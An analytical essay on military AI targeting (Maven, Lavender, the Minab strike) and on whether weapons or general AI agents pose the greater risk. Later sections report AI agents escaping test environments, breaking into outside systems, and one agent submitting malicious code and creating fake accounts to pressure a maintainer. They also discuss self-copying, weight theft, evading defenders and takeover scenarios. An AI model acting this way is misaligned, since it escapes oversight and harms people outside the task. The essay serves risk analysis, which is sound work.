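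That war also doubled Maven's users, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The ceiling on its contract is now over $1 billion. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

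The same official, Cameron Stanley, told Harper's conference audience that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Stanley's job includes promoting the system, and "helped" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying one that analysts had chosen years earlier. Nobody has published a breakdown of how Maven contributed to the strikes. Steckler accepts that AI greatly increased their speed and scale, but finds that this did not bring strategic success.

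### Where language models fit

Maven began with computer vision, which finds objects in pictures. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, works mainly on text. Headquarters staff can use one to get answers to typed questions about thousands of reports, summarize a day's intercepts or draft several plans for a commander to compare. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US defense and intelligence agencies would be able to use Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir's software. Anthropic and the Pentagon later had a dispute over limits on how the models could be used.

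Much less is publicly known about what language models have contributed to particular strikes. The officials Harper quotes on the Iran campaign credit "algorithms" and data but don't mention a language model, so their statements don't show what part, if any, language models played in picking the 13,000 targets.

A language model's errors can be harder to notice than those of vision software. If vision software labels a tractor as a launcher, an analyst can often see that it's a tractor. A language model can produce a fluent sentence that is false. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of a citation that credits a real author with an article that doesn't exist. A military summary might similarly state that troops have used a building since 2024, when the underlying report gives the year as 2014. To catch the mistake, someone has to check the report,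 even though the summary was supposed to save them from reading it.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

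Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) summarizes the reporting as saying that the data was allegedly out of date and that human oversight failed to catch the error. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of Bloomberg's findings, mentions only AI in its headline but lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes.

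The public accounts don't make clear what "recommended" means here. Vision software may have mistaken a school for a military building, or Maven may only have ranked an entry in an old target database that nobody had updated. In 1999, without any such system, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after targeters marked the wrong building and the databases meant to catch the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

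In both cases, a second check would have helped only if it had used new information. Even a conscientious analyst will probably approve a recommendation when checking it against the same outdated image. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but we can't infer from that what information the person had or how long they had to review it.

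### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has acknowledged using a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in Gaza. It marks buildings that the army says militants operate from. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets in the ten weeks of war to mid-December 2023. The army said AI had helped it select many of them quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

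Lavender reportedly identifies people as suspected militants. Most public information about it comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose investigation is reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024). They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine and suggests clues it could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

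The officers said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. The number depended on the threshold, which the army lowered on days with too few targets. At the lower threshold, the software began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. A person who worked with the team that trained it said the training data had included some of them as "Hamas operatives".

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm from a voice recording that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a listed man entered his family's home. Officers were reportedly allowed to accept the deaths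 of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In a written reply to *The Guardian*, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must verify each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

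The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, footage of which +972 and Local Call obtained. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The reported checking times are less certain. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to check targets was probably wrong. They also think the strikes reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. The officers' accounts don't fit together perfectly either. One dated the mass bombing of junior militants to the first week or two of the war, which would be before or just as the general approval came.

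There is good evidence that Israel had a tool for scoring people, and fair evidence that officers checked many junior targets very lightly for a time. The evidence for the 10 percent error rate is weaker, because it comes from one unpublished sample. Even a well-drawn sample of 300 names would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the rate would change whenever the army moved the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

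### What it would take to check a list

The reported figures are still useful for working out what a human check can achieve. Let N be the number of names, e the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong names that the check catches, and t the time per name. Then

wrong names that pass = N × e × (1 − c)

staff time = N × t.

With 37,000 names and a 10 percent error rate, the list contains 3,700 wrong names. The values of c and the two longer checking times below are invented. The table also assumes that no check removes a correct name.

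| Check | Time per name | Wrong names caught | Wrong names that pass | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person male? | 20 seconds | 25% | 2,775 | 206 |
| Read the file | 30 minutes | 50% | 1,850 | 18,500 |
| Compare with independent intelligence | 2 hours | 80% | 740 | 74,000 |

A hundred analysts could finish the shortest check in about two hours, but the longest would take them 74 days at ten hours a day. An army that wants to attack thousands of people within weeks would need many more analysts to do the longest check, and it may not have them. One of the Israeli officers defended the practice by saying that a junior militant didn't merit the time.

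The 25 percent figure is also a high estimate. If nearly all the wrongly marked people are men, as they would be if most are policemen or relatives using a militant's old phone, the first check catches almost none of them.

The same calculation gives a different result for the Iran campaign. Checking each of 13,000 targets for two hours would take 26,000 hours, or 684 hours a day over 38 days. That would occupy about 70 analysts working ten-hour days, in a military with 100,000 Maven users. Some targets appear too suddenly for a two-hour check, and few people can read satellite images of Iran well. But serious checking seems feasible even at that pace, at least for fixed buildings such as schools.

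### How readily people defer to a machine

More time helps only if people are willing to disagree with the software. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is accurate enough to rely on, is called "algorithm aversion".

Horowitz and Kahn tested both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, they received advice after giving a first answer and could then keep that answer or switch. The researchers attributed the advice at random to an AI or a human analyst, described as either well tested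 or still in testing. The advice was wrong in some rounds, also chosen at random.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had done well during practice also switched less. Participants were most likely to follow a human analyst described as extensively trained, so AI advice was not generally more persuasive than human advice.

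Switching is sensible when the advice is right, so these rates alone don't measure bias. In a follow-up, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Across all these rounds, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

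The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. It is based on about as many rounds as those in which participants received any AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The cadets' result is encouraging because it counts against the idea that soldiers simply obey computers. But nothing was at stake, the evidence needed to catch a mistake was on the screen, and the advice was wrong often enough to keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people make more of these errors with a system that is nearly always right. An officer who has seen Lavender's output confirmed nine times in ten may be less vigilant than a cadet in a 12-minute survey.

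Instructions and time limits may be a bigger problem than individual psychology. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, their superiors told them to treat its output almost as an order, and even a perfectly skeptical officer would have had only 20 seconds to review each target.

### When a human decision is only nominal

Critics argue that a system like this is autonomous in practice, however the rules classify it. One test is whether removing the person would change which strikes happen. With the check that the Israeli officers described, it would change only strikes aimed at women, and a simple program that recognizes female voices could do the same check. One officer said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". By the officers' account, the software was choosing the individual targets, even though a person approved every one.

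People still made the decisions that determined how many would die. They chose the threshold, the training data, the number of civilians they would accept killing and the policy of bombing family homes. Some of these choices were casual. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. People could also stop the mass strikes, and the officer who dated them to the first week or two said that the army did so mainly to save bombs.

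The critics are therefore right about how individual targets were selected, but not if they mean that the campaign ran without human direction. This also limits what a rule requiring human approval can achieve, since a reviewer can satisfy it with a click. A more informative rule would require armies to record how long reviewers spent on each target, what independent evidence they consulted and how often they rejected one. If 10 percent of a target list is known to be wrong and reviewers reject only 1 percent of the list, most of the errors get through.

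### Whether these systems can spare civilians

There is a serious case that decision-support systems can reduce civilian deaths. Software can compare every proposed strike with current maps of schools and hospitals, which tired people forget to do, and can detect when a building's use has changed. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). People without good software also make terrible mistakes, sometimes by overruling a machine. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

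Taking emotion out of targeting could lead to more killing as easily as less. The Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, but he added that the machine's coldness "made it easier".

The evidence so far doesn't show that AI targeting has reduced civilian harm. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could refine targeting but judges that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy. Shabibi's study of Maven's early years in Somalia found no sign that it reduced harm. The headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, may suggest that AI caused the rise, but the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so deaths could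 have risen without Maven. Researchers can't separate the two effects without knowing which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon won't release that information.

Even a real gain in accuracy might not save lives overall. If software halves the civilians killed per strike and the army then makes four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians die. The labor Maven saves could go into checking targets more carefully or into attacking more of them, and in Gaza and Iran most of it seems to have gone into attacking more.

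## How a weapon's danger differs from that of an AI with internet access

Two stories about AI out of control made the news in the summer of 2026. One was about the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. In the other, two experimental OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Gordon (2026), in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, treats the two incidents as a single danger. Gordon asks readers to imagine armed AI agents escaping the few limits that armies place on them, and says this is already happening in Ukraine.

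The Russian drones that investigators took apart had no antennas, so their software could go only where the drones flew, and people had chosen the destination. The OpenAI agents had no weapons, but they were acting on another company's computers, although nobody had sent them there.

People who worry about existential risk from AI often hold that a weapon and a general AI agent are dangerous in different ways. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

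1. A system threatens humanity as a whole only if fuel, ammunition, numbers and human upkeep don't cap the harm it can do.
2. All of these cap the autonomous weapons now in use, and the software in those weapons does one narrow task.
3. A general AI agent with network access could copy itself, gain money and computing power, and work through people, so the same caps might not hold it.

If the premises are true, an army could make all its drones fully autonomous without bringing them much closer to threatening humanity's survival by themselves.

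### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute criticizes news stories illustrated with red-eyed metal robots and writes that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". With one, it might beat the financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. Even if robots were physically impossible, it could pay people to do its work or trick them into doing it.

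The danger depends more on the AI being misaligned and superhuman than on its internet connection. A mediocre trading program has an internet connection too, and it mostly loses money. The institute offers no evidence that such an AI would succeed at these things, and it was writing when most people who worried about superhuman AI thought it was decades away. It also accepts that weapons can have goals. Its own example is a heat-seeking missile, whose behavior is easiest to explain as an attempt to hit its target, though the missile can pursue that goal in only one way and only once.

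Paul Scharre said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2020 that the stakes of autonomous weapons "might be big, but are certainly not existential". He made one exception, for autonomy in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which he called "basically nuts" and not a realistic prospect.

A few minutes later, Scharre said that he did worry about advanced malware. Software that could replicate, gather resources and adapt might "get out in the wild" and cause serious problems even if it had no goal that people would recognize. He pointed out that viruses spread without any goal beyond replication. He said that no such software existed yet.

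Scharre and the institute agree that the greater danger is in software, but for different reasons. The institute describes an AI that gets around every limit because it is smarter than anyone trying to stop it. Scharre describes malware that could be dangerous without being smart, provided it copies itself faster than people can remove it. Scharre's argument is easier to check because it depends on abilities that researchers can measure now.

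### How supply limits a weapon

A Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds and can fire 75 of them a second. If it began shooting at everything in range, it would run out after about 20 seconds and couldn't fire again until sailors reloaded it. A Harpy circles until its fuel runs out. A small attack drone's battery lasts less than an hour, and each drone depends on a factory, a truck, a crew and someone to retrain the recognition software when it snows.

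One thousand single-use drones can make at most 1,000 attacks before people bring more. At the success rates that CSIS reported for terminal guidance in Ukraine, 700 to 800 of those attacks would succeed. Even if a country built four million attack drones in a year and each killed one person, a rate far beyond anything seen in Ukraine, they would kill about 0.05 percent of the people alive. To kill that many again, the country would need another year of work from its factories and crews, and its enemies would have to have failed to adapt.

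Because its software is narrow, a weapon can't get around these limits. A commander who runs out of fuel can borrow or steal some, or change the plan, but a network trained to find propane tanks in camera images has no way to do these things.

However, a cap on the harm a weapon can do rules out a direct threat to humanity only if the cap is low enough. The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads are also limited in number and need constant upkeep, yet most people would still count them as a threat to civilization. Today's drones fall far short of the harm needed to threaten humanity directly, but that does not settle whether a small arsenal could start a much larger war.

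The cap could also rise. Factories that built and armed drones without workers would remove much of the need for human upkeep, but nothing like that exists.

Software grows differently. If one copy of a program makes another, and each of those makes another, then

number of copies after *n* doublings = the smaller of 2ⁿ and *C*

where *C* is the number of copies that the computers within reach can run. Ten doublings give 1,024 copies, about the same as the number of drones in the example. But the program uses nothing up when it makes an attack, so each copy can make another. Thirty-three doublings would give more copies than there are people. That can't happen with a large AI model, because *C* stops the growth long before then. How fast an agent can copy itself therefore matters less than how many suitable computers it can reach.

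### Dubber and Lazar on military cyber agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect the debate about weapons with the debate about AI escaping control. It concerns AI agents that states build to plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which Dubber and Lazar think two groups of researchers have overlooked. AI safety researchers, they say, worry about a superintelligence whose goals clash with ours but are vague about how it would do damage. Scholars of military ethics are more concrete but study physical weapons, asking questions such as who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Dubber and Lazar regard a single physical weapon that escapes control as something like an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel, ammunition or working parts.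 AI in control of nuclear or biological weapons would be far more dangerous, but they consider that danger well understood.

A cyber agent doesn't depend on a supply line, and it would have a destructive purpose from the start. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut them off is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. Smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. Such a system is useful only if it keeps working when its owners can't reach it, so a state would have a reason to build an agent that is hard to recall. Dubber and Lazar add that fear of falling behind would push states to deploy agents before testing them fully.

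This is why they think a military cyber agent could be dangerous long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A civilian agent that escaped human control would first have to acquire a harmful goal, through a training failure or from a malicious user. A military agent is already designed to attack, so it would only have to attack the wrong country or fail to stop.

Dubber and Lazar concede that a single model in one data center is as fragile as a single drone. The danger changes once the agent spreads copies of itself, either because its makers designed it to survive that way or because it works out that copies would help it finish its mission. They also imagine an agent that divides one model among many machines and stores each part more than once, so that it could keep running if defenders shut some machines down. Defenders would then have to find every part, and with billions of devices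 on the internet, they might never know whether they had succeeded.

Dubber and Lazar assessed how close this was in 2025 by going through the seven stages into which the arms company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack, from studying the target to doing the damage. They found AI tools that could help with every stage, though the tools were weakest at the last, where an agent has to decide for itself what to do inside a messy real network. There was no public evidence that any state had deployed a complete agent. They thought the remaining work was mainly fitting the parts together, and that this would be much easier than building a superintelligence.

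They answer three objections. The first is that such agents would be too brittle to work alone. They reply that software can interpret networks more easily than battlefields, because data on a network arrives already labeled. WannaCry and NotPetya, two tiny malicious programs that couldn't adapt, spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage. NotPetya is the better precedent, since Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine and it went on to cripple companies in many other countries. The second objection is that large models would be easy to spot as they moved between computers. They answer that companies have repeatedly failed to notice thieves copying hundreds of gigabytes. The third is that a treaty could prevent these agents, which they doubt. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and stolen code spreads more easily than uranium. A government also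 can't show inspectors the software flaws it exploits without making those flaws useless.

Dubber and Lazar are persuasive about motive, but the least convincing part of their case is the idea of one model scattered over many machines. They admit that delays and limited bandwidth would slow it down, but they call these engineering hurdles and guess that states could overcome them within a few years. Large models normally run on chips with very fast connections between them, and would be extremely slow if the chips were on different continents. A few dozen complete copies in ordinary data centers seem more plausible.

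Despite the comparison with superintelligence, the risk they describe is catastrophic rather than existential. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, is at the low end of their definition of a catastrophe. Months without power or clean water in a large country could kill more people, but humanity would recover.

Much of their practical advice is standard in cybersecurity. They want states to stop leaking cyber weapons and handing them to proxy groups, and operators to divide critical networks into separate segments and keep manual controls and offline records. A cyber agent has no built-in limit on the damage it can do, but manual controls would impose some limit at the target. An agent can do only limited harm to a waterworks that three people can run by hand.

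### Four systems that test the premises

The table applies the argument to four systems, including two that are harder to place.

| System | What its software can do | What limits its harm | Could it get past the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with no network | Recognize and hit a target | One battery, one warhead | No |
| Chatbot with no tools | Produce text on almost any subject | What readers do with the text | Only by persuading people |
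| Swarm directed by a general model | Drones: fly and strike. Model: almost any task done by computer | Drones: supply. Model: the networks it can reach | Drones: no. Model: perhaps |
| Military cyber agent | Plan and carry out cyberattacks | The computers it can reach and run on | Perhaps, if it can copy itself |

If engineers could fit the world's most capable model into a drone with no radio, it would still have only one battery, one warhead and no way to send a message, and it could do nothing after the flight ended. Removing the radio makes a drone more autonomous in the military sense, because nobody can call it back, but it also keeps the software inside the drone. A drone that no pilot can reach is therefore among the safest places to put a dangerous model in terms of the threat to humanity as a whole, however dangerous it is to people near the target.

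A chatbot with no tools has broad knowledge, and its maker may run thousands of copies at once, but it can only write. It can work through people at least a little, since someone might follow its instructions or run a program it wrote. It can't start anything itself or continue after the conversation ends. Developers can easily remove these limits, and routinely do, by connecting the chatbot to a browser or a terminal, which turns it into an agent.

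A swarm of 1,000 single-use drones can make at most 1,000 attacks, whoever directs it. If the model directing the drones runs on a sealed military network and can only send coordinates, it can aim them at the wrong people, but it has no other means of attack once they are gone. If the model can also reach the internet, it could still be running and able to act online after an enemy shot down every drone. It would have that ability even if it had never controlled any drones. Whether an AI beyond human control would need armed machines at some point is a separate question.

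Narrow software isn't always safe. A military cyber agent might be useless at everything except attacking networks, yet ammunition wouldn't limit it. The argument that a weapon's danger is limited therefore depends more on its need for supplies than on its narrow abilities. The argument also doesn't really divide military systems from civilian ones. The Pentagon's directive exempts cyber weapons, the one kind of autonomous weapon to which this argument doesn't apply.

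### What AI agents did in 2026

The tests and incidents of 2026 are direct evidence on whether a general agent could do what the third premise lists. Agents have become much better at working alone inside a realistic network, the ability that Dubber and Lazar considered weakest. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the attack, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

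That network was small and weakly defended. The AI Security Institute then built harder ones, and on December 1 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The designers had followed many recommended security practices and had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

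The test conditions favored the models. Testers had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Tests on real software and hardware gave a more mixed result. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of those in the top, "elite" category.

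Even so, AI models are clearly getting better at cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an estimate that the length of cyber task models could finish reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's previous estimate was 8 months, and the newest models at the time were already ahead of both trends. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the Zero Energy results support it. The definition nearly describes the central component of Dubber and Lazar's military cyber agent, and a private company now offers such a model commercially, with safeguards around it.

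Tests show what a model can do when asked, but in several incidents models did things that nobody had asked for. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real outside systems during security tests, usually by basic means (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). OpenAI later began publishing reports of its agents' misbehavior. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two of these as critical but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

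The clearest example of an agent trying to act through people came from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests in July. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, emphasizes that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including this one, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

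These agents had been told to hack something, under permissive rules, and they went further than their instructions allowed. That is weaker evidence about how an agent would behave when doing someone's accounts. But a military cyber agent would also be ordered to hack something, so the tests are realistic for that case.

None of these accounts describes the kind of copying that the argument depends on. An agent consists of a model, which runs on large computers in a data center, and software that lets the model use tools elsewhere. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, it acts on systems outside that environment, but the model normally stays in the data center. Its owner can still switch it off if the owner notices. To survive being switched off, a model would have to obtain its own weights, the very large file of numbers that defines it, and run them on a computer its owner doesn't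 control. The accounts also don't describe an agent that earned enough money to pay for its own computing.

The evidence from 2026 strongly supports the premise that agents can get into systems where they don't belong. It gives some support to the premise that they can work through people, since an agent tried this unprompted. It is much less clear from these events whether agents can copy and finance themselves outside their makers' control. Britain's AI Security Institute takes copying seriously enough to have built a set of tests for it, RepliBench, which appears in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

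An agent built on a model with freely downloadable weights largely avoids the theft problem, because it doesn't need to steal weights that are already public. In 2026 the institute found that recent open models did as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will become freely downloadable between March and June 2027.

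It is fair to object that the Future of Life Institute's version of the argument, which involves a superhuman AI, compares a real drone with an imaginary AI. Neither today's drones nor today's AI agents could end humanity by themselves, and drones have killed far more people. But an army that wants ten times as many attacks needs roughly ten times as many drones, with the workers and crews to match, whereas the limits on AI agents have loosened within months through improvements to the models alone.

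### Copies need computers

The most practical objection is that a large model can't run on just any device. Someone could copy a small worm to a billion phones, but a leading AI model needs expensive chips with a lot of memory, and a fairly small number of companies own most of those chips. Moving the model also takes time, since a one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a very large model, would take over two hours to send at one gigabit per second.

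Based on the Zero Energy figures of $168 for 15.4 hours of work, running one copy costs roughly $11 an hour. The 1,024 copies from the earlier example would cost about $11,000 an hour, or nearly $100 million a year. An agent would have to earn or steal that money, or take over computers that somebody else pays for, and any of these could attract attention.

Dubber and Lazar reply that an agent needn't spread everywhere and could put full copies only on machines able to run them, such as neglected clusters of chips. The low cost of running a few copies supports their reply. Ten would cost less than $1 million a year, and at the median speed they could attempt about 110 attacks a week on networks like Zero Energy. The price is also falling. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, more than twice as much as its successor's.

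A deeper version of the objection is that software also depends on human upkeep. Data centers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and staff, and an agent that destroyed the power grid would shut down many of its own copies. Dubber and Lazar say little about this dependence, which weakens the contrast between weapons and software. But a drone crew has to want the drone to fly, while data center staff keep the machines running for thousands of ordinary customers and may not know that one of them is an AI agent. The staff could stop the agent by switching everything off, but this would seriously harm all the other customers, so it is a much harder decision than not reloading a gun. The main protection is that cloud companies can check who is renting their chips and what for, if they choose to.

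### Copies meet defenders

The other objection is that people will fight back with AI of their own. Much of the evidence from late 2026 is encouraging. Software makers are repairing flaws at record rates, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each repair stops every copy of an agent from using that flaw. The leading laboratories also get the best models first and can offer them to defenders before attackers have anything comparable.

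Attackers have advantages too. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital, for example, can't let a defensive agent experiment on its own network, while an attacker doesn't care what breaks. No matching rise in attacks had appeared by then, but by late November the agency was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved was new, which suggests that many defenders could protect themselves with measures they already know about but haven't taken.

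An escaped agent would also have an advantage over defenders, who would have to remove every copy to stop it. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was still infecting computers more than ten years later, despite an international campaign against it and its inability to devise new tactics. OpenAI was slow to discover two critical incidents even though it was looking for its own agents, which also gives little confidence that defenders would find an escaped one.

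An agent that mostly hides is hard to find, but it also does little damage. Conficker, for example, did little with most of the machines it infected. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to use its copies. An attack on power or water would give defenders something to trace, and every government affected would start searching for the agent. Dubber and Lazar's agent only partly avoids this problem, by staying quiet until it strikes. After that, its success would depend on whether people could restore the power before it struck again.

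## Whether an AI beyond human control would need armed machines

When hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. An AI trying to keep the power off would have had to stop those workers. It might have bribed them or sent them false orders, or it might have used armed drones to keep them out of the substations. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether an AI that had escaped human control would ever need armed machines.

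### The view that it could do without them

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with an internet connection could get physical help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. Crime bosses have run their organizations from prison in much the same way. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, although it had only flattered them and hadn't tried to recruit anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology lab.

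Neither example is very strong. GPT-4o's fans asked a company to restore a product, which took little effort and broke no law. A crime boss in prison usually has armed men outside the prison, and other people fear them, so that example arguably suggests that weapons help.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could defeat humanity even without superintelligence. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first AI able to do any remote job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Some copies could earn money while others recruited human allies, who would rent property where the AIs could run servers safe from shutdown. From there the AIs could hack into other systems, design weapons and set up factories.

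At the $11 an hour that GPT-6.2 Astra cost in the Zero Energy test, running 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of world output. Ten billion dollars would pay for about 100,000 copies for a year, which would be an enormous staff of hackers but still too few to be a rival population.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps. Karnofsky describes more of these steps than most, but is vague about how the AIs' headquarters, starting with rented servers, would develop an arms industry.

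### The view that it would need machines

The journalist Timothy B. Lee took the other side in 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. Lee compares an AI that designed a new superweapon to Leo Szilard, the physicist who realized that a nuclear fission bomb was possible. Building the bomb took tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. The AI would also depend on the people who repair power lines and replace failed servers, so killing them would shut it down. Lee therefore wants people to stay firmly in charge of power plants, factories, robots and military drones, and thinks this is easier than making sure that no AI ever has harmful goals.

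Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone. One of them, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even launching every nuclear warhead in the world would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000. The team thought that a combination of pathogens, or the secret mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases, might succeed. But the AI would have to gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help it, stay hidden and carry on after the society that supported it had collapsed.

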